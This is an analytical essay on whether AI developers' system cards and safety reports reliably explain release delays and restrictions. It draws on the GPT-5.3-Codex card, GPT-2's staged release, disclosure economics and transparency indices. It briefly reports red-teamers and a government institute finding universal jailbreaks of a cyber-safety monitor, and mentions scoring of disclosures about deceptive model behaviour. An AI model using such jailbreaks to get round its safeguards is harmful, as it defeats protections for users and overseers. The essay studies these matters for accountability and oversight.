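# How far AI developers' system cards and safety reports can be trusted to explain why releases changed

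## What system cards are and what they say about release decisions

A system card is a document in which an AI developer describes how it tested a model it is releasing, which risks it found and what safeguards it added. Some developers call it a model card, usually when the document is shorter. Cards began as a voluntary practice, though some laws now require similar reports. They are also the main public record of how a company decided to release a model or hold it back, and the company writes that record itself.

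### A recent card

*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a fair example of a current system card. OpenAI published it on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs code over long tasks. The opening sections cover routine tests and safeguards. OpenAI measured how well the model avoided content that company policy forbids, but said it did not think these conversational tests reflected the real-world risk of a coding model. It also described the sandbox, an isolated environment where the model has no network access unless the user allows it, and how it trained the model to leave users' own edits in place.

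Most of the card concerns severe risks, which OpenAI handles under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in biology and chemistry, as it had other recent models. It placed the model below High in AI self-improvement, where High means performing like a good mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

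OpenAI relied on three tests for that judgement. The first was a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string. The second, CVE-Bench, is a public collection of real flaws in web applications. The third, Cyber Range, is a group of simulated networks that the model must attack in several steps. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the puzzles and barely better on CVE-Bench (90% against 87%), but it passed 12 of 15 Cyber Range scenarios where the predecessor had passed 8. The new label therefore rests largely on Cyber Range, a test that OpenAI built itself and on which one success in 16 attempts counts as a pass. OpenAI said that passing all three tests was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested the model, which solved nothing on one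 of the firm's suites, made up of multi-stage attack scenarios.

OpenAI's announcement of the classification fits this mixed evidence. The company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold, but was treating it as High as a precaution because it could not "rule out the possibility".

The card then describes the safeguards that the label triggers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations automatically, tracked suspicious accounts, and asked people who often use the riskier functions to prove their identity. It also published unfavourable test results. Hired attackers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat the monitor across a whole set of forbidden requests, and found six complete ones and 14 partial ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed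 another universal jailbreak in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the hired attackers' findings "are not blocking and will be remediated". Its explanation, half a sentence long, cited the nature of the jailbreaks and the depth of the other safeguards.

The decision on the safeguards as a whole takes up even less room. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, found that they "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", and it drew on an internal Safeguards Report that the card only summarises. OpenAI withheld the rest on the ground that some details could help attackers, which is plausible and also means that nobody outside can see everything the committee saw. (Critics later disputed whether the safeguards met OpenAI's own framework.)

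### Where the form came from

The original model card had a much narrower purpose. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that a record of one to two pages accompany any trained model. Mitchell and colleagues worried that buyers and users could not tell how a model performed for different groups of people. Researchers had already found that commercial face-recognition systems failed more often on darker-skinned women, but only after those systems were in use. The proposed card had nine sections, running from basic details and intended use through test data and results to ethical considerations and caveats. One of its prompts, "decision thresholds", refers to the cut-off between a classifier's yes and no outputs. None of the nine sections covers why a developer released the model or whether it considered holding it back.

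In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam. By May OpenAI was calling this approach staged release, which meant publishing a family of models in order of size, with time between the stages to study the effects. It also listed factors it had considered before the second stage, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others would build an equivalent, signs of real-world use, demand for good uses and the advice of outside experts.

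OpenAI published an unusual amount of GPT-2's release plan in advance. In August 2019 it wrote that it expected to release the largest version within a few months, but that misuse of the version then available, or a finding by one of its partners, could change this. It released the largest version nine months after first announcing GPT-2, and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The findings it published with the model were mixed. In a survey run by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the largest version's text only slightly more credible than text from the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10), which OpenAI counted in favour of release. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda.

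By then, OpenAI had also broadened its reason for staging the release. Other groups had published larger models since August, so holding GPT-2 back protected the public less than before. OpenAI explained that it had kept to the plan to give the field a test case of a full staged release. This was consistent with its first announcement, which had already called the decision an experiment, but it means that OpenAI gave at least two reasons for the delay.

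Outsiders offered another explanation, that OpenAI was after hype. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an essay by a former OpenAI intern, discussed this accusation. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but doubted that "all the fanfare was warranted". His own institute had also released a language model in stages. OpenAI's posts can't settle the question, because the company could have written them out of caution or for publicity.

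OpenAI published a model card with the last GPT-2 release, following the Mitchell template, and explained its release decision in separate blog posts. It combined the two in 2023 in its *GPT-4 System Card*, which runs to about sixty pages and is also appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card credits earlier model cards and system cards as its inspiration. The word "system" reflects its wider scope, which includes usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts probe GPT-4, and compared an early version with the launch version to show what its safety work had changed. It stated that the card was "not comprehensive" and that it had picked its examples to illustrate particular harms.

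The GPT-4 card also has a gap that recurs in later cards. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. The card describes the testing and repair done in between, but readers can't tell from a list of tests whether that work determined how long OpenAI waited or merely took place during the wait.

The longest system cards run to hundreds of pages, while Google DeepMind describes the more than fifty documents linked from its *Model cards* page as "simple, structured overviews". *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, found that OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards built around safety tests, while Meta used the same name for 22 documents about its own products, many of them on how Facebook and Instagram rank what users see. Microsoft publishes similar documents called "Transparency Notes".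 The paper criticizes the lack of standard content or format, which makes the documents hard to compare. It also means that no template requires developers to include a section on why a model came out when and as it did.

### The promises that made cards expected

Two rounds of voluntary commitments gave the public reason to expect this practice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made commitments to the US government on 21 July 2023. One was to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) repeats the wording, which covers "all new significant model public releases within scope" and says the reports should include the safety evaluations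 the company carried out, including those for dangerous capabilities.

The promise in that sentence applies only when a company releases a model publicly. If a company finishes a model, dislikes what it finds and shelves it, the promise doesn't require a report, nor does it require one for a model that stays in internal use. The 2023 commitments therefore require the least documentation when a company cancels a release, which is the most drastic change it can make.

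The second round came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the UK government announced that 16 companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, had signed up. They made promises about their policies more than about individual models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which says each company would publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the frameworks had to set out the thresholds at which a company would consider a risk intolerable, and the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

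In the Seoul text, the companies said they expected their approach to evolve as the science did, and they promised to be open about such changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". That promise covers changes of approach. It is much harder to read as a duty to explain why a particular model was released late or reached fewer people than planned.

### From threshold to decision

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy that sets risk thresholds and says what must happen when a model reaches them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the intended sequence. OpenAI names a kind of severe harm, in this case large-scale cyberattack, and defines a level of capability that would make it markedly easier. It then chooses tests that stand in for that capability and runs them before release. If the results reach the threshold, OpenAI must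 add safeguards before releasing the model. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reported this rule for models rated High. According to OpenAI (2025), the Safety Advisory Group then assesses the risk level and the safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, while a board committee oversees major releases.

Publishing the rule and the test results only partly explains a release decision, because the company still has to make two judgements that no published number settles. It has to decide whether the test scores amount to the capability, and when OpenAI was unsure about this for GPT-5.3-Codex, it chose the more cautious answer. It also has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI accepted six known universal jailbreaks. Both decisions may well have been right, but the framework would also have allowed different decisions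 on the same evidence.

### Release changes, and three kinds of claim about them

A release change is anything that alters how or when a model comes out, such as a delay, a restriction of access to selected users, an added safeguard, a pause, a withdrawal after launch or a cancellation. GPT-2's release combined a delay with restricted access, since partners received the larger versions before the public did. Outside events can also disrupt a release plan. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that the model's weights, the files needed to run it independently, leaked 12 days later.

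Some release changes are hard even to detect. Outsiders can't recognize a delay without knowing the original plan, and companies seldom publish their plans as OpenAI did for GPT-2. When OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training ended, outsiders had no earlier planned date to compare it with.

OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-5.3-Codex on the first day but held back full access through its API, which lets outside developers build the model into their own software and run it at scale. It also reserved some sensitive security uses for vetted professionals. The public account of these release changes mixes three kinds of claim, some easier for outsiders to check than others.

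Claims about what the company tested and found are the easiest to check. OpenAI gave Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart early access, and they ran their own tests. After release, anyone with enough skill and money can try similar tests, although OpenAI keeps Cyber Range internal.

Claims about what the company decided are usually easy for outsiders to confirm. Developers can try the API on launch day to see whether it works, and Goldman could report the restrictions as facts about the product.

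The card gives a reason for the High label but not for the API delay. It presents the label as a precaution, next to the test results that prompted it. It mentions an API launch only in a passage about tracking abusive accounts, as something still to come. The link between the delay and cyber risk comes from Goldman's article, which says the limits reflected OpenAI's view that the model had crossed a new risk threshold. That reading is sensible, since an attacker would want to run a model at scale. But a shortage of computing capacity, or a wish to steer developers toward OpenAI's own coding tools, could also have caused the delay. No evidence suggests that either played a part, though the card wouldn't show it if they had.

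This third kind of claim is the hardest to check because it concerns how a few people inside a company weighed competing considerations, and the company holds nearly all the evidence. Even if a card describes every test and restriction accurately, readers may still not know whether the reason it gives for a decision was the real one.

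## What a company's own account can prove about its reasons

Suppose a company delays a model and says a safety problem was the reason. How much outsiders learn from this depends on what the company would have said if the reason had been different. If it would have cited safety anyway, they learn nothing about the reason from its explanation, even if the explanation is true.

### The likelihood ratio

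The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favors one explanation over a rival. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the rival is true. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, an observer multiplies their prior odds by this ratio. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) builds a theory of information on this rule. He calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth, so the ratio is 1 and beliefs don't change.

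In this illustrative example, an outsider starts with a 40% chance that a safety finding decided a model's delay, meaning that the company would otherwise have released it on time. Companies cite safety in 95% of the delays that a safety finding decided. They also cite it in 60% of other delays, because safety is a respectable reason to offer. They are therefore about 1.6 times as likely to cite safety when a safety finding decided the delay. Of 1,000 such delays, a safety finding decided 400, and companies cite safety in 380 of those and in 360 of the other 600. The citation is correct in 380 of 740 cases, so the outsider should move from 40% to about 51%.

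The outsider learns much more if the company gives no safety reason. That happens in 20 of the 400 cases and 240 of the 600, so the probability drops to about 8%.

Suppose a dated internal memo also surfaces in which staff give the finding as the reason for the delay. If outsiders would see such a memo in 50% of the cases where safety decided the matter and in 10% of the others, its ratio is 5. Together with the citation, the memo raises the probability that safety decided the matter to about 84%.

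The 60% matters most here, and it is the hardest figure to estimate, because outsiders seldom learn the real reason for a delay and so can't count how often companies misstate it. Someone who trusts the industry might put it at 20%, in which case the citation alone would raise the probability that the cited reason is the real one to 76%. A cynic might put it at 95%, and would then be right to ignore the citation. I expect much of the disagreement about how far to trust system cards comes down to this number.

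### Evidence that shares a source

An outsider can multiply ratios like this only if each item adds new information. If a company cites safety in its system card, then in a blog post, then in an interview with its chief executive, treating these as three separate pieces of evidence would take the outsider from 40% to 73%. But once a company has settled on an explanation, its staff will repeat it whether or not it is true. The second and third statements therefore have a ratio close to 1, and the outsider should stay at the 51% reached after the first. The same goes for a news article whose only source is the company's spokesperson.

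The memo can have this problem too. The 10% figure assumed that a company with a false public explanation was no more likely than any other to have a matching memo in its files. But a company that expects awkward questions might write one. If 30% of companies that falsely cite safety have such a memo, its ratio falls from 5 to 1.7, and the outsider ends up 64% confident instead of 84%. Who released the memo also matters, because a company that searches thousands of internal messages for one that supports its account will probably find one. A memo is most useful as evidence if its writers did not expect outsiders to read it and someone other than the company chose to release it.

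### What silence reveals

The drop to 8% when a company cites no safety reason resembles a result in the economics of disclosure. Two economists argued in 1981 that sellers will reveal good news they can prove, so buyers should take silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a box that can hold 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples and cannot lie. If he says there are at least six, there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. If he says nothing, buyers can assume that the box is empty.

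In Milgrom's model, a salesman can likewise withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best by disclosing everything that matters to them. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, shows this step by step with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their averages, the silent students average 2.9, so any of them above 2.9 gains by revealing too. Once they do, the average of the silent students falls to 2.45, more students reveal theirs, and the process continues to the bottom of the range.

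On this reasoning, a developer with reassuring test results would publish them, so readers should assume the worst about any test missing from a system card. But the argument works only for claims that outsiders can check. Grossman contrasts a diamond seller who states a weight with a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. A score on a public test is more like the diamond's weight, though even test claims can be hard to check. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the cards for freely downloadable models often gave general warnings and no test protocol. A statement such as "We delayed the model out of caution" is more like the doctor's boast, so the disclosure argument applies much better to test results than to reasons.

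Readers must also be able to notice what is missing. Milgrom's result assumes that a buyer can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". He also finds that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman presents the most favourable ones. A system card of several hundred pages looks a lot like this case, because most readers see only the summary and the company decides what goes into it. The company can mislead them through selective disclosure, publishing true information while leaving out what would change their conclusion.

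Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not hurt their business. In the best-known version of his answer, as Smith presents it, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager has any information, so managers with bad news can stay silent and look the same as those with no news.

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 developers could each test a model for some dangerous capability, that a fifth of the models have it, and that only half the developers run the test. Forty get good results and publish them. Ten get bad results and say nothing, as do the 50 that never ran the test. Ten of those 50 also have a dangerous model without knowing it. So 20 of the 60 silent developers have a dangerous model, and a reader should put the chance that any one of them does at a third. That is higher than the 20% for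 models in general, but the ten developers hiding bad results are still far better off than if readers had assumed the worst. Silence is stronger evidence of a dangerous model when testing is more common. If 90 developers ran the test, the chance would rise to 71%.

Safety tests also produce ambiguous results, which make bad results easier to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a seller whose test is sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers cannot tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. Disclosure can also do harm. In Smith's grades example, if revealing a grade is as bad for a student as losing 0.3 of a point, everyone below 2.6 stays silent, including some students well above the bottom. OpenAI argues that disclosure would do harm in its case too, because publishing more about its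 safeguards would help attackers. If that is right, its silence need not mean that the details are embarrassing.

Dye's objection applies to reasons too. The 8% figure rests on the assumption that every company explains its delays. If half of them never do, whatever the reason for the delay, silence about safety would lower the outsider's estimate only from 40% to 33%. A briefing on research methods by TASO, a British centre for evidence on higher education, borrows the example of someone who feels in a pocket for change and finds none, which is strong evidence that the pocket has none. Finding no reason for a delay on a company's blog is weaker evidence, because the blog is only one of the places where a reason might be.

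### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists often have to explain a single event from documents and testimony, without a large set of similar events to compare. One of their methods, process tracing, looks for the traces that each possible explanation should have left behind. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out a classification of such evidence that goes back to Stephen Van Evera's work of 1997. It has four kinds of test, of which the hoop test and the smoking-gun test are the most useful here. (The other two are the straw in the wind, which only nudges the odds, and the doubly decisive test, which settles the matter and is rare.)

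An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain possible, but passing does not confirm it. Suppose a company says a test result in March delayed a launch. The result must have come before the decision, so if emails show that managers had already postponed the launch in February, outsiders can reject the explanation. If the dates fit, the explanation remains possible, but so do others. For example, the company may have been waiting for computer chips and kept testing in the meantime. Similarly, the gap between GPT-4's training and its release is consistent with OpenAI's explanation for it but does not confirm it.

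Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms an explanation if found, but failing to find it weakens the explanation only slightly. Suppose someone obtains minutes of a launch meeting, which record that the model was ready to ship, testers reported a new finding, and the executive in charge postponed the launch because of it. Such minutes would be very unlikely to exist if the finding had not mattered. But companies rarely publish minutes, so an outsider should not conclude much from not having seen any.

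Hoop tests and smoking guns are special cases of the likelihood ratio. Hoop evidence is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true, and a smoking gun is very unlikely to exist if the explanation is false. In the illustrative example, the company's public citation of safety behaves like a hoop test, since finding it raises the outsider's confidence in the explanation only from 40% to 51%, while its absence lowers that confidence to 8%. The memo is a weak smoking gun, since finding it raises the 51% to 84% and not finding it lowers the figure to 37%.

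Collier warns that whether evidence counts as proof or only a hint depends on the investigator's assumptions. In his example from a Sherlock Holmes story, a racehorse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. A reader who finds the knife extraordinary will take it as proof that he meant to injure the horse, while one who finds it merely odd will take it as a hint. Likewise, if a company's lawyers put a safety rationale into the file for every launch, the launch minutes are only a hint of the company's reasons.

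Single pieces of evidence rarely settle a question, so investigators also work by elimination, as Holmes does when he clears the human suspects until only the horse is left. An outsider could try to rule out a chip shortage, an unfinished product and a rival's launch as reasons for a model's delay. But this form of elimination assumes that only one explanation can be right.

### Several sufficient reasons

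A company can easily have more than one reason for a delay. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in the same week that managers learn they won't have enough chips to serve customers, and either problem alone would have delayed the launch by a month. The usual test for a cause, the counterfactual test, is whether the outcome would have been different without it. If either problem had been absent, the other would still have delayed the launch by a month. Taken literally, the test implies that neither problem caused the delay, which can't be right.

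Distinguishing necessary from sufficient conditions resolves the puzzle. Blatter (2012), in *Taking Terminology and Timing Seriously*, calls a condition necessary if the outcome happens only when the condition is present, and sufficient if the outcome always happens when the condition is present. Here the flaw is sufficient for the delay but not necessary.

If a company would have released a model a month late anyway, it can still truthfully say "we delayed the model because of a safety flaw", in the sense that the flaw was enough to cause the delay. But readers are likely to think the company gave up a month of revenue for safety. The illustrative example had to define "decided" for the same reason. Its 40% covered only cases where the company would otherwise have released on time, and an outsider who counted every case in which a safety finding was sufficient would have to start with a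 higher figure.

Blatter also distinguishes causes that add up from causes that interact. When causes add up, a minor safety worry and a minor engineering problem might together delay a launch that neither would delay alone, though a bigger worry could have been enough by itself. When causes interact, neither could delay the launch alone, however big. For example, a dangerous capability might hold up a release only because the safeguards for it are unfinished, and the unfinished safeguards might matter only because the capability is there. It then makes little sense to ask whether "safety" or "engineering" was the real reason.

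Outsiders can sometimes separate a company's reasons by watching what it does after one of them no longer applies. OpenAI kept to its staged release of GPT-2 after other groups had published larger models, so by then its wish to complete the experiment was apparently reason enough. The form of a release change can also help identify the reason. A chip shortage would explain a model's late release, but not a company's decision to then offer it only to vetted security researchers.

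Blatter counts participants' own accounts of their motives, which he calls "confessions", among the main kinds of evidence in process tracing. But he says researchers have to combine these accounts with counterfactual reasoning or some theory of how the causes work.

### Honest mistakes about reasons

Even an honest account can be wrong. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their choices and report a plausible one instead. In one of their studies, passers-by compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost all said it had not.

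I think this carries over to companies only in part. A company can consult minutes and messages instead of relying on introspection, and usually several people were present and can correct one another. But committee members can agree to delay a model, each for a different reason, and then there may be no single reason for the company to report. The people who write the system card may also not have taken part in the decision.

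Sociologists have described two ways an organisation's account of itself can drift from what it does. Diane Vaughan explained the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger partly by "structural secrecy", in which specialisation keeps any one part of an organisation from seeing the whole. Other scholars, among them John Meyer and Brian Rowan, described organisations that keep the structure they display separate from the work they do. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their safety policies, Zhu (2026) points out that these theories lead to different predictions. Structural secrecy should leave gaps in the record that don't favour the organisation, whereas a separation between display and practice should make unfavourable facts harder to see than favourable ones. The same check would work on stated reasons, if someone collected enough cases in which the real reason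 later came out. Honest confusion should produce mistakes that make a company look worse about as often as better.

### The case for believing the company

Still, the people who made the decision know things about it that nobody else does. An outsider who suspects that a company held a model back for publicity, or because it was short of chips, often has only the plausibility of that story to go on. The 40% starting point already includes that plausibility, so it shouldn't be counted again. Even weak evidence, with a ratio of 1.6, should therefore count for more than a plausible guess.

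False statements are also risky because employees leave and talk to journalists, internal documents leak, and some misleading statements carry legal penalties. These risks should push the 60% figure down. But a false reason is less risky than a false test score because outsiders can't check it as easily, and vague wording like "we needed more time to get this right" is hard to contradict. The possibility of leaks can also make successful concealment more valuable, because people who expect bad news to leak trust a company more when nothing has leaked.

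The best reason to believe some self-reports is that they are statements against interest, admissions that hurt the speaker and that few people would make if they were false. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that an embarrassing failed training run caused a delay. If a company would admit this 30% of the time when it was true and 2% of the time when it was false, the admission is 15 times as likely when true, and it raises the probability to a little over 60%. By comparison, citing safety changed the outsider's estimate by about 11 points.

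Companies do admit things that can hurt them. Smith notes that managers often disclose bad news, and cites a 2020 study which found that standard models of voluntary disclosure cannot explain how often managers forecast it. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet.

It is hard to tell which admissions hurt an AI developer. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release gives up revenue and may attract regulators, but it also tells investors and customers that the model is powerful, which is why people accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2. An admission that safeguards failed, or that the company broke its own policy, has much less of this advertising value, but it is good evidence only of the thing admitted. OpenAI's report of six universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards was good evidence that the jailbreaks existed,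 and perhaps some evidence of candour in general, but little evidence of why the company held back full API access.

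## What studies of the cards find included and left out

Since 2023, several research groups have used checklists to record what developers disclose and omit in system cards and similar documents. Most of the checklist questions concern test results, training data or company policies, and few concern release decisions. The answers can still help readers judge a company's stated reasons for a release decision, because a company that delays a model over a test result is asking readers to accept its account of the test.

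### Chemical and biological tests

The most detailed checklist is STREAM, a standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that yield a score.

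STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Under the first five groups, a developer should explain which threat a test relates to and what score would be worrying or reassuring, give an example question, and describe the questions and the grading. It should identify the exact version of the model it tested, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and repeated attempts it used to draw out the model's best performance (elicitation). It should also report how uncertain the scores are and compare them with human experts' scores, or explain why it can't.

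The sixth group, on interpretation, is the most relevant to the release decision. It covers how the developer connects its overall conclusion to the test results, which results would have led to a different conclusion, and how the developer expects models to perform in the near future. It also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before deployment and whether they disagreed about what the results meant. A developer that disclosed all of this would give outsiders a fair idea of whether a test could have stopped a release.

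Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed then available. For most of the tests, two of the researchers scored the report independently, and all three researchers then met to settle disagreements. They also sent their findings to the companies' safety teams for comment.

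Of the 23 criteria in one study's tally, eight were fully met by at least one report and 16 were at least partly met by at least one. No single company did nearly that well. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. None of the companies even partly met the other seven criteria, which included giving example questions, fully describing elicitation, and stating concretely which results would have overturned their conclusions.

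Reed and colleagues also examined cases in which a missing detail changes how a reader would understand a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though on one test the experts had faced a harder format, so that comparison favors the model. Someone who read only Google's chart would have learned that the model was somewhat better than the last one, but not that it was at or above expert level on written tests.

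OpenAI's report on o3 includes the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI asked for the one correct answer among several, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, recommends asking for every correct answer, which is harder. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so OpenAI's version had probably become too easy to show an improvement. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI published the report, so the choice of the easier format is not evidence that OpenAI was trying to hide anything.

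For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without giving a sample question. Readers therefore can't tell whether the questions ask for facts from a textbook or for a workable plan.

The comparison is small, and Reed and colleagues say that reasonable readers could disagree with some of its scores. They also say that model reports seem to be getting more detailed over time. But they chose companies that were ahead of the field, so the findings are more likely to make the industry look too good than too bad.

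### Scores for whole companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Thirty-four concern what went into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies then saw their draft scores and could clarify or add to their disclosures, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

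The Foundation Model Transparency Index gave companies an average score of 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The 2025 average isn't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the questions changed. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were reworked versions of old ones. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

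The method also contributed to the 2024 peak. That year the researchers asked companies to write reports for the Index, and the companies used them to publish new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Wan and colleagues compiled the reports themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

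Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs published its computing, energy and carbon figures in 2024 but withheld them in 2025, although its total score was among the highest. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14. Stanford University (2025) connects the lower scores with Meta's failure to publish a technical report for Llama 4 and Google's delay in publishing one for Gemini 2.5. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, raised their scores, and IBM's 95 is the highest so far. Because the two years had so few questions in common, nobody can say how much of the 17-point fall came from the companies rather than the new questions.

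Companies earned 69% of the available points on the questions about release, including the points for publishing terms of use and a log of changes, which every company earned. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed risk thresholds, the levels at which they would add screening or decide not to release a model. Seven described the stages of release. Google wrote that deployment "may start with testing internally", then extend to trusted testers and then to a small group of users. That is Google's general policy, and it doesn't show which steps Gemini 2.5 went through or how long each one took. None of the 100 questions covers why a company released a model when it did or why it limited who could use it.

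In the Index, 12 of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models could do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI ran risk tests before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose a company to lawsuits. Milgrom's salesman, who discloses whatever favours the product, would do the same. But some of the other nine companies may never have run risk tests, as in Dye's model.

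### An automated index

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, replaced the human scorers with software. Their program searches the web for documents about a model, and three language models judge by majority vote whether the documents cover each topic in detail, only mention it or omit it. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars. Safety tests and severe risks account for 45 of the 100 points, and developers lost the most points there. Across the 50 models, they lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deceptive behaviour by models, 124 on false statements (hallucinations) and 116 on child safety.

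Studies can be cited to call xAI either open or secretive. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI in their top group, with about 80% of the points, but on the Stanford index it scored 14 out of 100 and tied for last place with Midjourney. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3 for the index, while Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed the card for the later Grok 4.1. The criteria also differed. The index gives about a third of its points to training data, computing power and other inputs, on which xAI disclosed almost nothing.

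The studies also use different scorers. Wan and colleagues tried an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports. For each company, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 questions. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and they concluded that experts still had to check its work. An index that uses language models as judges could give companies credit for such material.

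Neither scoring system covers the reasons for a release. Mamirov and colleagues give half a point for stating the model's release date and none for explaining it.

### Who tested, with what access and for how long

A test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. If testers found few problems after three days with a version of the model that refused dangerous questions, the model may have had few problems, or the testers may not have had enough time or access to find them.

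Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. They scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items. The reports did fairly well on what the testers examined (1.25 on average) and how they examined it (1.15). They did badly on the testers' access and resources (0.35) and worst on what Staufer and colleagues call integrity (0.15), which covers how the company chose the testers, who paid them and whether they had conflicts of interest. Only seven reports specified any of the testers' resources, such as level of access to the model, computing power or time. Three gave details of how the organisation selected testers or of the contracts, and these details tended to be about the people who provided human comparison scores.

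Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten people who work on evaluations. Some said companies' wish to ship quickly often conflicts with specifying when testing starts and ends and which model version testers get at each stage. One said testing time can be hard to measure when the work is chaotic. These problems would explain some missing dates even if companies had no wish to hide them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 benchmark results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result, outsiders supplied these settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did. The data come mostly from shared databases, so they may omit a setting that a developer mentioned only in a long PDF.

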